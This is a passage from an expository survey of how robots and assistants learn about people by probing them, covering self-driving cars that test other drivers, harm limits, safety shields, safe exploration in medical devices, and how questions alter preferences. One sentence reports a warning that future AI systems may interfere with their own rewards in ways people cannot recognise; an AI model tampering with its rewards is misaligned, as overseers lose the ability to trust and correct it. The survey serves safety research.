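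The optimisation produced a manoeuvre for each of three situations without anyone having programmed it. On a highway, the car edged into the lane of a driver beside it, or braked in front of a driver behind it. At an intersection, it inched forward.

Eight people aged 21 to 26 then drove in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Each drove attentively in some runs and played a game on a phone in others. The probing car identified their state significantly more accurately than a car that only watched. Averaged over both cars, the estimated probability that a driver was attentive was 0.66 for attentive drivers and 0.34 for distracted ones. The test was fairly easy, since there were only two states and the phone game made them very different.

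A distracted driver reveals their state by failing to brake, so the probe is most dangerous to the people it is meant to detect. The car in the study returned to its own lane when the driver beside it was distracted, braked less in front of a distracted driver, and backed up at the intersection to make space. But it could make these adjustments only after the driver had failed to react. Sadigh and colleagues say that safe exploration will be crucial, and that they did not test whether people accept being probed.

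### A tree of possible reactions

Like the mutual information score for questions, the information term rewards knowledge whether or not the car can use it. *Active Uncertainty Reduction for Human-Robot Interaction* (Hu and Fisac, 2022) instead uses an implicit method, in which knowledge counts only if it allows better driving.

The planner models two kinds of hidden trait in a person. One is continuous, such as how distracted or cooperative the person is. The other is a mode, such as preferring the left or right lane. At an intersection, the mode describes what the person expects of the robot: that it will play its part in an equilibrium, do what is worst for them, do what is best for them, or not matter at all. The response model mixes several Boltzmann policies in proportions set by the continuous trait.

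After each observation, the robot updates its belief by Bayes' rule. It then spreads the belief out slightly, because a person's traits can change while they drive. An exact update would soon become unmanageable, so Hu and Fisac approximate the person's actions with bell curves.

The robot then plans over a tree of scenarios. The root is the present situation, and each branch represents one possible combination of traits and random disturbances. The first few steps are the dual part, in which the tree keeps branching and the robot updates its belief at each new node using the reaction that led there. It can plan a different action for each node. The remaining steps are the exploitation part, in which each branch continues without splitting and the robot plans as if it will learn nothing more. This keeps the tree small. With three branches per step, six steps of branching would give 729 endpoints,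 while two dual steps followed by four exploitation steps give nine. The robot carries out only the first action and then builds a new tree.

Updating the belief inside the tree makes probing worthwhile. Suppose a car wants to merge ahead of a driver who will make room with probability 0.6. Waiting delays the car by 6 seconds. Merging at once causes no delay if the driver makes room, but otherwise causes a near miss as bad as a 40-second delay. Edging over first adds a 1-second delay and reveals what the driver will do.

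| Planner | What it does | Expected cost to the car |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty-equivalent | Merges at once | 16 |
| Cautious | Waits | 6 |
| Dual | Edges over, then merges or waits | 3.4 |

The cautious planner calculates no benefit from edging over, because in its plan it would be just as uncertain afterwards and would still have to wait, for a total cost of 7.

### Comparison with four other planners

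Hu and Fisac compared their planner with four others in simulated driving. One was an explicit dual planner that used Sadigh and colleagues' information term with a tuned weight. The other three didn't plan to learn. They were a scenario tree without belief updates from observations, a certainty-equivalent planner, and a planner that infers which equilibrium of a driving game the person is following and plays its own part in that equilibrium. All five used the same driving costs and the same method of inferring traits.

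Hu and Fisac also tested several designs of each planner, with different acceleration limits and penalties for getting too close. They ran 100 trials per design, varying the starting positions, the disturbances and the way the person's traits changed. The implicit dual planner's collision rate stayed below 15 per cent even in its least conservative design. A rate near that would be intolerable on a road, so the figure is useful only for comparing planners. The explicit dual planner also had few collisions, but its driving costs were consistently higher.

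In one trial, the driver's lane preference switched while the robot was trying to overtake. The implicit planner had approached along the centre of the road, which let it predict the driver's lane more accurately and left it room to swerve. It avoided a collision, while the planners that didn't plan to learn, including the certainty-equivalent one, crashed. In another trial, the driver was willing to let the robot pass. The implicit planner overtook in 6 seconds. The equilibrium planner was still behind the driver when the trial ended at 10 seconds, because it had never done anything that would reveal that the driver would let it pass.

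No real people took part. A game-theoretic model controlled the simulated drivers, and Hu and Fisac used the same technique to build the robot's response model. The robot therefore had to work out which known kind of driver it had met, but it never met one whose behaviour its model couldn't describe. Planning also took longer than the 0.2-second time step, at 0.48 seconds on average with one person nearby and about 4 seconds with three.

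The comparison is still some evidence for implicit methods, since the explicit planner depends on a weight that somebody has to tune. *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023) also reports benefits from probing in simulated driving, but proposes replacing its hand-designed probing objective.

### A robot that keeps its distance

Another way to deal with uncertainty about how people react is to stay away from them. *Safe and Efficient Exploration of Human Models During Human-Robot Interaction* (Pandya and Liu, 2022) simulated a person walking towards a goal while a robot moved nearby. The goal attracted the person and the robot repelled them, more strongly at close range. A risk-seeking robot went where its model of the person was most uncertain, a risk-averse robot went where the model was least uncertain, and a risk-neutral robot headed for its own goal.

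When the robots had a model of how people walk but not of how they react to robots, the risk-averse robot moved away from the person. Its predictions quickly became accurate, because a distant robot barely affects a person. But it never learned its own effect on people, so its model did badly in new situations where it had to operate near them. Its mistake resembles that of a seller whose forecasts are accurate only at the price it charges. The risk-seeking robot ended up with a much better model.

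The robot learned the better model by getting closer to the person. A safety controller intervened whenever the robot was about to come too close, which happened an average of 19.7 times per 100 time steps for the risk-seeking robot, 6.3 times for the risk-neutral one and 0.9 times for the risk-averse one.

Active exploration made no difference when the robot was unsure only of how people walk by themselves. It could learn that equally well from anywhere, so its movements had no dual effect.

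Pandya and Liu also varied how strongly the robot affected the person. When the person reacted noticeably while the robot was outside the minimum distance, the safety controller hardly reduced what the risk-seeking robot learned. When the person reacted only at closer range, the controller reduced learning considerably. A robot can therefore learn from a safe distance about people who give way early, but not about those who react late. These results also come only from simulation.

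### Small cars and busier roads

Knaup, D'sa and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Control for Interactive Autonomous Merging with Model Predictive Diffusion*, moved from simulation to small-scale cars on an indoor track. A robot car had about 15 metres to merge with two others that were driving too close together to let it in. One of the two, chosen at random, was "friendly", meaning that a person watching increased its following distance if the robot tried to merge in front of it. The robot didn't know which car was friendly. It ran 12 trials with each of three planners.

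| | No planned learning | Earlier dual planner | New dual planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged in time | 58% | 100% | 100% |
| Average distance needed (failures count as 15 m) | 10.5 m | 7.1 m | 4.3 m |
| Average closest distance to another car | 0.53 m | 0.52 m | 0.53 m |
| Average acceleration | 0.04 m/s² | 0.05 m/s² | 0.07 m/s² |

The planner without planned learning merged only when it happened to be next to the friendly car. The dual planners tried one car, and if it didn't yield, they moved on to the other. They came no closer to the other cars on average, though they accelerated more. This is better evidence than a simulation, because a person's decisions didn't follow the robot's response model. But the person followed a rule about when to yield, and a real motorist might hesitate or change their mind.

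A controller may need to probe only briefly. *Situation-Aware Interactive MPC Switching for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one that uses a dual planner only when there is something worth finding out. It used the dual planner for 8.6 per cent of a simulated merge. A short burst of acceleration made the other driver yield, and the controller then switched to a simpler method.

Newer planners deal with more realistic traffic. Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues (2026), in *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions*, replaced the hand-written response model with a neural network trained on real traffic. For each path the car might take, the network generates several ways the surrounding drivers could react. In 20 simulated merges from an on-ramp, the car had no collisions, while four simpler planners collided in 10 to 25 per cent of runs.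 The sample is small enough that a planner with a true collision rate of 10 per cent would have about a one in eight chance of completing all 20 runs without a collision.

Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *GNN-Accelerated Mixed-Integer Dual MPC for Interactive Driving*, extended dual planning to several lanes and several reacting drivers. In a simulated roundabout, their car edges towards the outer lane to test whether a driver blocking its exit will yield. The car leaves if the driver yields and goes round again otherwise. The planner models only two kinds of driver, a cautious one who slows down to open a gap and an aggressive one who speeds up to close it. A neural network settles about three-quarters of the yes-or-no decisions in advance, which makes planning 2.5 times as fast, but still too slow for real time on the laptop chip they used.

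### When a reaction misleads

These planners all assume that people notice the probe. In the driving-simulator study *In the driver's mind* (2024), people decided whether to overtake while an automated car approached from the other direction. The car sped up or slowed down to influence them, but the study found no evidence that this changed what they did. Even braking at 5 m/s² for two seconds had no significant effect. The participants may have been unable to see the change in speed at that distance or on that screen. In an earlier experiment at a narrow passage, drivers did adapt.

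If a driver doesn't notice a probe, the planner can easily draw the wrong conclusion. In the example with attentive and distracted drivers, a lack of reaction lowers the probability that the driver is attentive from 50 to 11 per cent. If the driver was attentive but couldn't see such a small movement, the planner has wrongly assigned a high probability to "distracted".

A reaction can also depend more on the probe than on the person. *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (2026) describes a car that tries to learn another driver's intentions while also trying to get them to yield. In its merging example, the driver eventually gives way and the car infers that they are cooperative. But a driver may brake only to avoid a crash. A good response model would give both cooperative and aggressive drivers a high probability of braking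 at that point, so the car would learn almost nothing from seeing the driver brake.

Feng (2026), in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, raises the same problem for people inside the car. A vehicle that explains its manoeuvres, asks questions and prepares the driver to take over helps shape the behaviour it observes. Established findings about attention and trust may not apply to such vehicles, because those findings depend on how researchers elicited the behaviour. Feng would judge these vehicles by whether drivers understand them, rely on them appropriately and can act in time.

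### Whose costs count

With the thermostat, the person who put up with the experiment also got the more comfortable room. On the road, the people in the probing car benefit, but another driver has to brake. That driver will probably never meet the car again, so they won't benefit from what it learns about them.

Hu and Fisac point out that an optimal dual planner probes only as far as probing improves the robot's own expected performance. This prevents pointless experiments, but it doesn't protect the other driver, because the designer decides what counts as performance. They say their paper "focuses on the robot's own performance" and suggest that others could adapt the method to include altruism.

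The newer planners have the same gap. Knaup and colleagues' objective covers the robot car's progress and effort, with penalties for collisions, leaving the road and merging in the wrong place. Zhu and colleagues count the robot car's speed, lane position and control effort, and penalise it for breaking safety margins. Mustafa and colleagues count path tracking, speed and collision risk. The safety terms benefit the other driver, but none of these objectives includes a penalty for making that driver brake hard, lose five seconds or get a fright.

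In the merging example, suppose making room delays the other driver by 4 seconds, and being edged towards without making room is as unpleasant to them as losing 3 seconds. Their average loss from the probe is then equivalent to $0.6 \times 4 + 0.4 \times 3 = 3.6$ seconds. Adding the car's own loss of 3.4 gives 7.0, so the car should wait, for a total loss of 6. A planner would still probe if it ignored the other driver's losses or gave them less than about 72 per cent of the weight of its own.

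Counting the other driver's costs doesn't rule out probing. If waiting would take 60 seconds instead of 6, the average cost of edging over would be 25 for the car and 28.6 for the car and the other driver together, so it would clearly be worthwhile. This matters because a car that never imposes on anyone may never get into dense traffic, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem.

*Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) presents a planner that accounts for the inconvenience a car causes other drivers. It measures this relative to how well off the other driver could have been, so it doesn't count delays the driver would have had anyway, such as those from a traffic jam. Including courtesy also helped explain how people drive. According to the paper, the balance between courtesy and selfishness is hard to set, and copying it from human drivers might not give the balance people want from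 a car.

Human drivers seem to probe each other. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pride and Prejudice*, fitted a model of lane changes to recordings of real traffic. Their model driver gets a reward for what a move is expected to reveal about the other driver and a penalty for the braking it is expected to force on surrounding cars. Modelling this communication reduced the error in predicting necessary lane changes by up to 20 per cent. Drivers varied considerably in how much they valued probing, so a designer who wanted a car to behave like a human driver would still have to choose which driver to imitate.

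To include the other driver's costs, the designer needs one model of what that driver will do and another of what is bad for them. Many of these planners already use an estimate of what the driver wants to predict their reactions, but that estimate can be a bad measure of harm. Sadigh and colleagues represent distraction by giving the driver less reason to avoid a collision. This predicts well, but a planner that also used it to measure harm would give a near miss less weight when the driver is looking at their phone.

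The courteous planner accounts for only one other driver at a time, but the burden on other drivers adds up across many encounters. If each of 10,000 cars makes the probe in the merging example ten times a day, their passengers save a total of 72 hours a day compared with waiting, while other drivers bear a burden equivalent to losing 100 hours.

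## Limits on harm while the system is still learning

A planner that counts another driver's lost seconds is more considerate than one that doesn't, but it will still frighten the driver if the benefit is large enough. A harm limit doesn't allow that trade, but it also rules out some useful experiments.

### The price of a limit

In the two-day thermostat problem, the best first action was a change of 0.87 degrees, for an expected total discomfort of 5.75. If the assistant may change the temperature by at most half a degree on the first day, the same formula gives a total of 6.25. The limit adds 0.5 to the expected discomfort, but probing within it is still much better than never probing, which gives a total of 8.

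| Largest change allowed on day one | Best change | Average total | Total for someone who wanted two degrees the other way |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0.87 | 5.75 | 9.21 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 5.79 | 8.79 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 6.25 | 8.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 7.26 | 8.26 |
| 0 | 0 | 8.00 | 8.00 |

The last column shows whom the limit protects. Someone who wanted the room two degrees cooler, and found it warmer instead, loses 1.21 from the unlimited probe and only 0.25 from the half-degree one. Tightening the limit to a quarter of a degree doesn't help this person more, because the assistant then learns so little that day two is worse. The limit hurts someone who wanted the change that the assistant happened to make. Their total rises from 2.3 to 4.25 under the half-degree limit.

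A designer could get the same half-degree probe by replacing the limit with a penalty for harm that gives the discomfort of probing four times its usual weight. The two designs differ when knowledge becomes more valuable. If the assistant will use what it learns for 100 days, the fourfold weight permits a probe of 2.2 degrees, while the limit still permits only half a degree. The assistant can make up for the smaller probe by repeating it, since 39 half-degree probes provide as much information as the single 3.1-degree change that would be best without a limit or extra weight. They also add the same total expected discomfort, compared with leaving the heating alone. But repetition takes longer, so the person waits more than a month for a temperature that suits them.

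The designer also has to decide what the limit covers. In the figures above, it applies only on the first day, so the assistant may make a large change on day two if the person's reaction suggests that they want one. If the half-degree limit stays in force, the total rises to about 7.35, because the assistant often learns that a bigger change would help but isn't allowed to make it. One compromise is to limit how far the assistant may depart from its best estimate of what the person wants. This restricts experiments while still allowing large changes that the assistant expects to help, but it doesn't protect the person if the estimate is badly wrong.

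### Overriding a plan when danger is near

A limit on temperature is easy to enforce because the assistant controls the temperature directly. A collision between two cars depends on both drivers, so a limit on each action considered alone wouldn't be enough. Roboticists often use shielding, in which a supervisor monitors the planner and overrides it when danger is close.

*SHARP* (Hu, Nakamura and Fisac, 2021) gives a general definition of a shield. The designer first specifies the failures to avoid. In the paper's overtaking example, the robot car fails if it comes within 5.5 metres of the other car lengthwise and 2 metres sideways, or if it leaves the road. The designer then computes a safe set of situations and a fallback policy that can keep the car inside that set whatever the other driver does. Before each action, the shield checks whether any response by the other driver could take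 the cars out of the safe set. If so, the car follows the fallback policy instead.

The guarantee holds however reckless or badly informed the planner is. This makes shielding attractive for a system that is still learning, since its response model may be wrong. But the designer has to know how both cars move and the limits of what the other driver could do. The car also has to observe positions accurately, which Hu and colleagues acknowledge is often unrealistic. Finally, the designer must be able to define the failure as a region to stay out of, which is possible for a collision but would be much harder for "making someone feel watched".

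Overrides have drawbacks too, since the fallback is usually an emergency manoeuvre. A planner that doesn't account for its shield keeps making plans that the shield interrupts. SHARP therefore uses a belief about the driver's intentions to predict when future overrides might occur, and includes these possible overrides in the plan. Across the test scenarios, it improved performance by at least 16 per cent on average over a planner that avoided collisions but ignored the shield. Two of the scenarios each used 50 recorded trajectories of human drivers, who couldn't react to the simulated car, and the third used a simulated driver that reacted to it.

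A robot that guards against everything a person could possibly do may be unable to move in a tight space. Inala, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Human-Interactive Control via Shielding*, instead assume that drivers put avoiding a collision above everything else and expect that the robot may brake. They also assume that a driver who can't otherwise be sure of staying safe will brake at least half as hard as the robot would, perhaps while steering.

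Their shield checks each planned action by calculating a region that contains every position the robot and the person could reach if the robot took the action and then braked, while the person braked and steered in any of the permitted ways. If no collision is possible within that region and both cars end up at rest, the robot takes the action. Otherwise it brakes at once. Inala and colleagues prove that a robot that starts from rest and follows this rule never collides with anyone who behaves as assumed.

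In simulations of merging, crossing and turning left, the shielded robot was always safe with simulated people, even though its underlying planner ignored them. Then 18 real users drove against it with a keyboard, under instructions to put safety first but try to reach their goal before the robot. Some of the shielded runs were unsafe, evidently because at least some users didn't drive the way the shield's safety theorem assumes. An unshielded planner designed to avoid people was somewhat safer than the shielded one, but significantly slower. Inala and colleagues had tuned the shield to be as aggressive as possible while staying safe with simulated people, and they suggest more conservative settings for real ones.

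The fallback can also be dangerous. Stopping on a motorway or in the middle of a junction is unsafe, so Inala and colleagues tested versions that pull over or clear the junction before braking. A system that adjusts someone's medication would need similar care, because stopping some drugs suddenly does more harm than continuing them.

A shield changes what the system can learn, as the robots that kept their distance from a pedestrian showed, and what the system learns changes how much the shield restricts it. The controller that Pandya and Liu used keeps a wider margin when it is less sure how the person will move, so a robot with a better model has more room to act. A robot that sought out uncertainty could safely reach a larger set of positions than one that only headed for its goal when the person reacted clearly from outside the minimum distance, but not when the person reacted only at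 close range.

Their limit is also probabilistic. At each step, the controller must have at least a 99.7 per cent chance of satisfying its safety condition, assuming it estimates its own uncertainty correctly. If it only just met that standard at each of 1,000 independent steps, the chance of at least one failure would be about 95 per cent. A designer who wants to limit the chance of failure over a whole winter has to set a much stricter limit for each hour.

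### Widening a set of safe settings

Shielding requires a model of danger before the system starts. In safe Bayesian optimisation, the system instead starts from a setting known to be safe and moves outwards to find where the danger begins. The standard example is SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015.

Suppose the assistant must never let someone's comfort fall below 4 on a scale of 10. It knows that 20 °C is safe, and the designer has told it that comfort changes by at most 2 points per degree. It tries 20 °C, and the person's reports show that their comfort is at least 6. Comfort can't fall below 4 within one degree of that, so the assistant adds everything from 19 to 21 °C to the safe set. It then tries 21 °C and finds that comfort is at least 7, which extends the set to 22.5 °C. At 22.5 °C it finds only 4.5, so it can go no further than 22.75 °C.

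In general, a setting $x$ joins the safe set if the set already contains some $x'$ with

$$\ell(x') - L\,|x - x'| \ge h,$$

where $h$ is the lowest acceptable comfort, $L$ is the steepest possible slope, and $\ell(x')$ is a cautious estimate of comfort at $x'$ that allows for noise in the reports. Within the safe set, SafeOpt tests uncertain settings that might be the best or might allow the set to grow.

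The method fails if comfort can drop faster than the designer assumed. A slope of 2 points per degree may be reasonable for a healthy adult in an ordinary room, but no useful slope describes a nut allergy. The system also can't reach a good setting when the ones in between are bad. If someone is comfortable at 17 °C under a thick duvet and at 22 °C without one, but miserable in between, an assistant that starts at 22 °C will never discover that 17 °C works, even though it might be the better setting.

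### Trials on people's bodies

Medical devices are an obvious use for these methods because settings that suit one patient may hurt another. Sui and colleagues included therapeutic spinal cord stimulation among their tests of SafeOpt. This therapy sends current through electrodes near the spinal cord, and a badly chosen pattern may hurt the patient. Brain stimulation poses a similar problem because the current needed to relieve symptoms may be close to the level that causes side effects, and the safe range varies between patients.

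Li, Tucker and colleagues (2020), in *ROIAL*, studied Atalante, an exoskeleton made by Wandercraft that walks for people with paraplegia. They varied the length and duration of its steps and how far the pelvis rolled and pitched, which gave 1,750 possible gaits. Three people without disabilities each tried 40 of them. After each gait, the wearer rated it very bad, bad, neutral or good, and could also say whether it was better than the one before. "Very bad" meant that the wearer felt so unsafe or uncomfortable that they never wanted to repeat it.

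The ratings matter because comparisons can't reveal a limit. A wearer may prefer one gait to another and find both intolerable. The system combined the two kinds of answer and chose each new gait by mutual information, the usual score for questions. It considered only gaits that satisfied

$$\hat f(x) + \lambda\,\sigma(x) > b,$$

where $\hat f(x)$ is the gait's estimated value to the wearer, $\sigma(x)$ is the uncertainty of that estimate and $b$ is the boundary of "very bad". A negative $\lambda$ makes the rule cautious, as SafeOpt is. A positive one gives uncertain gaits the benefit of the doubt, including some that the system's best guess places in the "very bad" category.

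For the human trial, Li and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.45. They argue that methods like SafeOpt are too conservative when people can tolerate an occasional bad experience. This seems reasonable for three volunteers trying different ways of walking, but their simulations suggest that the system could have been more cautious without learning much less. With $\lambda$ at −0.45, it tried fewer very bad settings, and its predictions for the acceptable ones were about as good as with no restriction.

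Thirty of each person's gaits were used to train the system, and the other ten to test its predictions. Most predictions were within one category of the wearer's rating, although the system had explored less than 2 per cent of the possible gaits. All three people strongly disliked the gaits with the least pelvis roll and pitch, but they disagreed about step length and duration. The system excluded from the ten test gaits any that it predicted would be very bad. During training, it could learn where the region of very bad gaits began only after someone had tried a gait in or near that region and reported on it.

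Li and colleagues say that firm conclusions about preferred gaits would require trials with people who have complete paralysis of the legs. The limit may be harder to enforce in those trials, because many people with paraplegia have little feeling in their legs and could rate a gait as comfortable while it was injuring them.

### Asking about behaviour that hasn't happened

The wearer of an exoskeleton has to walk in it to rate a gait, but people can recognise some dangers, such as a robot falling off a cliff, without experiencing them. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) built a method called ReQueST on this idea in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*.

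1. The system learns a model of how the world responds to actions, from recordings of earlier behaviour.
2. It uses the model to make up new behaviour and shows it to the user.
3. The user labels each moment as good, neutral or unsafe.
4. The system trains several reward models on the labels and returns to step 2, until the user is satisfied.
5. Only then does it act in the world, choosing the plan with the highest predicted reward.

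The system makes up four kinds of behaviour for the user to label. The first is behaviour for which the reward models' predictions differ, and the second is behaviour unlike anything the user has already labelled. The third is behaviour with the highest predicted reward, which exposes cases where a reward model wrongly predicts a high reward for bad behaviour. The fourth is behaviour with the lowest predicted reward, which provides examples of danger. A further term keeps the behaviour realistic enough for the user to judge.

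In one test, a simulated agent had to reach a goal without entering a trap. During training it started far from the trap, so methods that learned only from real behaviour had no examples of the trap, and their agents failed 75 per cent of the time when they were later started near it. ReQueST had users label imagined positions in the trap, learned to recognise all the unsafe positions, and produced an agent that never entered the trap. The users in these experiments were simulated and always labelled positions correctly.

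The same approach could help a robot that meets lava its designer hadn't thought about, but only if its model of the world already includes lava. Learning that model may be dangerous too. Reddy and colleagues trained theirs on random behaviour and acknowledge that this can lead to unsafe states. They suggest using safe demonstrations by an expert instead, and point out that one model can be reused for many later tasks.

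Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, tried this with real people. In a video-game-like world, an agent had to collect three apples without falling off the edge of a platform. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the world while trying to stay on the platform, and the system learned its model from recordings of their exploration. Contractors then spent ten hours watching 700 imagined clips and drawing a curve for each to show how well the agent was doing from moment to moment.

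A standard learning agent fell off at least 900 times before it learned not to. Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, all of them mistakes by the contractors while exploring. When Rahtz and colleagues removed those recordings and repeated the process, the final agent was about as safe, so it needed no examples of falls to learn to avoid them. The final agent collected only two apples on average, while the standard agent collected all three.

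The method depends on people recognising danger, and it works best when they can see it approaching. An agent near a cliff edge can learn that it is getting too close, but a robot holding a porcelain cup over a stone floor gets no such warning, because the cup is safe until the grip opens. Rahtz and colleagues also warn that future systems may interfere with their own rewards in ways that people can't recognise.

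A clip can show that a wheelchair would tip over, but not how a room at 17 °C would feel after three hours. Perrault and Boutilier assume that people answer better about conditions they have experienced. If they are right, imagined trials would be less reliable for preferences of this second kind. Imagined trials also aren't always harmless to the people who judge them. The contractors did extremely monotonous work for hours, and in one round some reported mild motion sickness.

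### Harm that cannot be undone

Most theories of learning assume that a system can recover from any mistake. For example, the pricing policies with close to the lowest possible loss never stop experimenting, which is acceptable because a bad price does the seller no lasting damage. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) show what happens when a system may not be able to recover from a mistake, in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*.

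An agent that might be in any environment a computer could simulate is asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment, its expected reward eventually approaches the best achievable from its current position. This standard is weak because an agent that has fallen into a pit can meet it by doing as well as possible in the pit.

An asymptotically optimal agent must try everything over and over. Suppose an agent presses a red button 50 times with bad results and then stops for good. Some possible environment matches everything the agent has seen but gives the maximum reward forever after the 51st press. The agent would do badly in that environment, so it isn't asymptotically optimal. The same argument applies to the 52nd press and to every other course of action the agent could follow.

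If one of these courses of action has at least a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent each time it is tried, the agent's chance of surviving 500 attempts is below 0.7 per cent, and its chance of surviving unlimited attempts is zero. Cohen and colleagues prove that the agent is therefore, with probability one, eventually either destroyed or incapacitated, meaning that it can no longer bring about its own destruction. Their proof assumes that the real environment does not offer near-maximum rewards forever, because an agent that found such rewards could stop exploring.

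The theorem covers any event, so it applies to the agent killing its user as well as to the agent being destroyed. An agent that explores this thoroughly will eventually cause any harm that it remains able to cause. The theorem doesn't limit how long this takes, and it could take longer than the agent will ever run. But it does mean that exploring everything is unsafe even if each experiment is only slightly dangerous, contrary to a common hope.

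An exact dual controller avoids this result by giving up asymptotic optimality. It stops probing when the expected benefit is too small. Cohen and colleagues give the example of an agent that can always earn half a point, or try an action that may start yielding a full point at some unknown time. If the action still yields nothing at step 100, the probability that it never will is 102 in 103, so further attempts aren't worth the lost half-points. The agent may be permanently wrong about the action, but this seems a sensible risk.

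A controller of this kind still treats destruction as a penalty, and it estimates the danger from its own belief. Cohen and colleagues therefore propose an agent, Mentee, that leaves exploration to a mentor. At each step, Mentee either takes the action it expects to be best or lets the mentor choose. It defers more often when it expects to learn more from the mentor's next actions. Because its initial belief leaves only a finite amount to learn, the probability of deferring falls to zero, and in the long run Mentee gets at least as much reward as the mentor would. The proof requires that Mentee's initial belief give some probability to the true environment and to the mentor's true way of acting, and that rewards in the distant future count for little.

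In a simulated grid of 100 squares, each square had a 20 per cent chance of holding a permanent trap. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7 per cent of steps. It did better than the mentor and better than three agents that explored by themselves until they fell into traps. Mentee's exploration is as safe as its mentor, but its overall safety is not guaranteed, because it could still walk into a trap while taking the action it believes is best.

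An earlier method by Kosoy closes that gap for simpler environments with a finite number of fully visible states. The agent takes an action in a state only if it has already seen the mentor take that action there. This is a harm limit in the strict sense, but the agent would have to call the mentor every time in a world where no situation ever repeats exactly.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) addresses this problem by letting the agent apply what it has learned to similar situations. It defines a catastrophe as any irreparable harm and scores each step by the probability of avoiding one. The chance of avoiding catastrophe over a series of steps is the product of these probabilities, so small risks add up. An assistant that is 99.9 per cent safe each day has only a 37 per cent chance of completing 1,000 days without a catastrophe.

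In general, the agent has to call the mentor at a constant rate forever or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. If the right action can change arbitrarily from one situation to the next, the mentor's earlier answers don't help the agent predict which action will be catastrophic. But if the mentor's way of acting is simple enough that an ordinary algorithm could learn it from examples in a world without catastrophes, the agent can call the mentor on a smaller and smaller share of steps, and both that share and the gap between its performance and the mentor's approach zero as the number of steps grows. The mentor must still be reliable, because the agent learns to be only about as safe as the mentor.

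### Asking which side effects are acceptable

Someone who asks a robot to clean the kitchen may not want to supervise its every move. Zhang, Durfee and Singh proposed in 2018 that a robot should change only the features of its surroundings that the user has said it may change. If the user hasn't said whether a change is allowed, the robot must ask first or avoid making it.

Suppose the robot has permission to take a 60-second route to the kitchen. It could get there in 20 seconds by crossing a rug with wet wheels, in 30 by moving a chair, or in 70 by stepping past a sleeping dog. It doesn't know whether the user would accept any of these, and it may ask only one question. The dog isn't worth asking about, since the permitted route is faster. If the robot asks about the chair and the user says no, it takes the 60-second route, though the user might have let it cross the rug and save 40 seconds.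 If it asks about the rug and the user says no, it again takes the 60-second route, though the user might have let it move the chair and save 30 seconds. It asks about the rug because the possible loss is smaller.

This rule, called minimax regret, minimises the largest possible loss from not knowing the remaining answers. Unlike the expected value of information, it doesn't require probabilities. The robot never crosses the rug just because the user probably wouldn't mind, however much time crossing would save.

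The designer has to give the robot a list of features it might change, such as rugs and chairs, and the robot has to predict which of them each plan would affect. If the designer leaves out the noise the robot makes, it won't ask before driving through the nursery at nap time.

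## When questions and trials change what people want

Most of the methods described so far assume that a probe, even an unpleasant one, reveals what a person wants without changing it. There is good evidence that probes sometimes do change what people want, although the effects vary a lot in size and some experiments have found none.

### Preferences that form during the question

Slovic argued in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that people often construct a preference when asked about it, rather than reporting one they already had. Much of the evidence comes from preference reversals, in which people may choose a bet with a high chance of a small prize over one with a low chance of a large prize, but then put a higher price on the second bet. Both methods should show which bet a person values more, yet they produce opposite rankings. Lichtenstein and Slovic, in a later book also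 called *The Construction of Preference*, note that choosing and pricing give systematically different results, so carelessness alone doesn't explain the reversals. The book also has a chapter on a replication in Las Vegas.

This is a serious problem for a system that learns by Bayes' rule. If one assistant asks people to choose and another asks them to name prices, the two may reach different conclusions about the same person, and asking more questions will only make each assistant more confident.

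Answering a question can also change a person's later answers. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research showing that people who have just made a choice often come to value the chosen option more and the rejected one less, mostly when their initial preference was weak or uncertain. Suppose someone who hardly cares whether the room is at 20 or 22 °C says "22" and then starts to like 22 °C a little more. When they give the same answer next week, the assistant will treat it as confirmation, although its own question helped produce it.

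### Asking people what they intend to do

Questions can also affect behaviour. In *Does Measuring Intent Change Behavior*, Morwitz and colleagues (1993) found that asking people once whether they intended to buy a product made them more likely to buy it. In a sample of more than 40,000 people, a question about buying a car raised car purchases over the next six months by more than 35 per cent. Asking repeatedly made people with little intention of buying less likely to buy. Both effects were weaker among people who had experience with the product.

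Wood, Conner and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*, combined 116 published tests of such questions. The average effect was $d = 0.24$, where $d$ is the difference between people who were asked and people who weren't, measured in standard deviations. If behaviour follows a bell curve, the average person who was asked ranks above about 59 per cent of those who weren't. The effect was larger for easy and socially desirable behaviour and among students. Wood and colleagues tested four explanations, including that a question brings an existing attitude to mind, and found little support for any of them.

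The true effect may be much smaller. In a commentary on Wood and colleagues' *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*, Rodrigues, French and Sniehotta (2016) compared its results for health behaviour with those of their own earlier review. Wood and colleagues included studies without random assignment and found an effect of 0.29. The earlier review used only randomised trials and found 0.09, which would put the average person who was asked above 54 per cent of those who were not. Both reviews found signs that studies with no effect had gone unpublished. The only preregistered trial in the earlier review found no effect, and neither did two large later trials, on bowel cancer screening and organ donation.

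Rodrigues and colleagues were defending their own review, but randomised and preregistered trials do deserve more weight, so the lower figure is probably closer to the truth. These studies measured what people did, not what they wanted. Someone may exercise more because a questionnaire reminded them to, without caring more about exercise. One question about the heating is therefore unlikely to change anybody's taste much. We can infer less from the trials about an assistant that asks and acts every day for years.

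### A probe that moves the taste it measures

The two-day thermostat calculation shows what happens if the probe changes the person's taste. The best first-day change was 0.87 degrees, for an expected total discomfort of 5.75. Suppose the person's favourite temperature moves overnight by half of that change, or 0.43 degrees, and the assistant knows this. On day two it adds 0.43 degrees to its estimate of the original taste. The total discomfort then depends on whether each day is measured against the original taste or the changed one.

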